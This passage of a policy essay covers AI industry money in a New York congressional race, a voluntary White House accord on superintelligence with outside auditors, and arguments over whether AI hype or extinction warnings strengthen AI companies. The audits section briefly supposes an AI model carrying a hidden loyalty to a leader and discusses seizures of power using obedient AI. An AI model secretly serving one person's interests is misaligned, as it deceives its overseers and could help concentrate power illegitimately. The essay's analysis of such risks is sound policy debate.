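Too many other things affected the race to tell what the AI money did. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* reports that a grandson of President Kennedy came third with nearly 11%. Some observers think the attacks helped Bores by making him better known. In his victory speech, Lasher disowned both sides' super PACs and promised not to take his cues from the AI companies.

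Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about deterring other politicians. In 2024 a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, which showed other politicians that opposing the industry could put their seats at risk. If the same tactic works for AI, legislators will decide not to sponsor some bills, and those decisions are much harder to count than votes.

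Schneier and Sanders see the money on both sides as advertising. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic both profit from the "mystique", the idea that controlling their products is the world's most important challenge. They want organisers to keep superintelligence out of such races. Leading the Future's attacks on Bores don't fit this view well, because they would do little to impress voters with the power of AI. Its advertisements criticised him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with many government contracts, and for taking donations from Palantir employees.

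Bores shows that someone can take AI's power seriously without siding with its makers. He expected AI to be powerful enough to need a kill switch, which is also why he wanted to tax the companies and own part of them.

### Audits and the White House accord

Outside audits can appeal both to sceptics, who hope auditors will expose AI companies' empty claims, and to people who fear AI, who hope auditors will find dangerous abilities before a model is released. But an audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and slightly more for advising it. It approved accounts that turned out to hide enormous debts.

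On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Each account of concentrated power gives a reason to be dissatisfied with the voluntary accord. People worried about corporate money can object that the companies will still police themselves, and can cite the accord as a reason why states needn't pass laws. People worried about entrenchment can object that the signatories are among the largest companies in the industry, though a voluntary promise at least doesn't stop a start-up from competing with them.

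The accord looks weakest to people who worry about a seizure of power. A board committee might question a chief executive about his use of an unreleased model, but it has no authority over a president. An auditor who finds a hidden loyalty in a model has to report it, and under an agreement that the White House oversees, the report may go to the person the model is loyal to. An audit law would need to make auditors report such findings to several recipients, for instance Congress and the courts as well as the executive.

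### What the companies gain when people believe them

The AI Now Institute argues that anyone who accepts the companies' claims about AI's future strengthens the companies. In *The AGI Mythology*, it says that once people believe artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most of what people can do, is coming, AGI seems to justify any sacrifice. Its example is Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, who dismissed AI's damage to the climate on the grounds that people aren't organised to solve climate change and AI has a better chance. The institute adds that warnings of extinction have much the same effect, because they too portray AI as all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

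The charge covers investment, government support and freedom from regulation. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings caused the investment boom that followed ChatGPT. Belief in AI's abilities attracts investors, but so do sales, and belief and sales have grown together.

There is better evidence that companies' allies use a race with China to argue against regulation. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose to China. The argument did not persuade the Senate, which rejected the ban 99 to 1 in a public vote. In December Trump pursued a similar aim without Congress by signing an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

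The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says such rhetoric presents the companies as too strategically important to fail. In *The Big AI State*, a brief published by the research institute Data & Society, Chen (2026) reports that the administration ordered agencies to weaken environmental protections and permit requirements so that companies could build data centres. But he thinks "deregulation" is the wrong word for its policy as a whole. He describes a government that reduces the risk of building data centres, opens foreign markets to American AI and buys shares in important suppliers. If he is right, presidents and AI companies could gain influence over each other, which should interest people who worry about coups.

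None of this shows that warnings of danger helped the companies. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Trump administration accepted that AI was powerful but rejected most of the warnings about it. In the AI Now Institute's own historical example, no one was predicting human extinction when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s. It spent the money because it wanted new military technology and feared that Japan would dominate AI.

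Governments that believe a technology is powerful may also restrain it. Nuclear weapons led to an arms race, but also to a 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. A government that believes AI is powerful could likewise race to build it or restrain it, depending on what else it believes.

In one case, AI's strength helped a large company. American courts ruled in 2024 and 2025 that Google held illegal monopolies in search and in advertising technology, and the Justice Department asked for Google to be forced to sell its Chrome browser. The AI Now Institute had warned that companies would use AI as an excuse to escape such action. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with Google's search engine, though he made Google share some data with rivals. He was responding to products that people really used in place of a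 search engine, so this isn't an example of hype fooling a court.

Other writers argue that fears about advanced AI distract from present power as well as present harms. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* calls the distraction intentional and points to institutions such as Britain's AI Security Institute, whose work centres on extreme risks. Mueller, in *The Myth of AGI*, argues that fears of AGI rest on three related fallacies and distract people who govern digital technology. But the existence of a safety institute doesn't show what the government would otherwise have funded. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent distraction among members of the public, and nobody has run a comparable test on ministers.

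### What people miss when they dismiss AI

The opposite charge is that people who dismiss AI will fail to notice when a ruler no longer needs the rest of us. This is unfair as a claim about surveillance and the police. The AI Now Institute says AI often doesn't work, and also campaigns against its use in immigration enforcement, the military and the dismantling of federal agencies. Someone who thinks a face recognition system makes constant mistakes has an extra reason to stop the police from using it.

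The charge is fairer about AI that works and follows instructions. The institute's programme includes stronger unions, antitrust action, an end to companies assessing themselves, and strict limits on the most harmful uses. Those limits could be written to cover a chief executive who uses a model against his own government. But it is hard for people to write rules for a danger they regard as a sales pitch, and the programme's summary focuses on workers, consumers and public services.

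This is an inference from one organisation's priorities. Nobody has shown that people who rate AI's abilities lowest support fewer safeguards against its misuse by leaders. The charge would fail if a survey found that people who dismiss AI are as likely as others to support requiring two officials to approve the army's use of it.

The gap matters most for one of the sceptics' favourite remedies, the "Public AI" that Schneier and Sanders want. Governments or other public bodies would develop it for everyone's benefit instead of for private profit, which would take power from the companies. If AI remains weak, the worst outcome is probably a waste of public money. If it becomes strong, the government will own a system that can do the work of its officials and soldiers, and citizens will need to know who can give it orders and who can overrule them.
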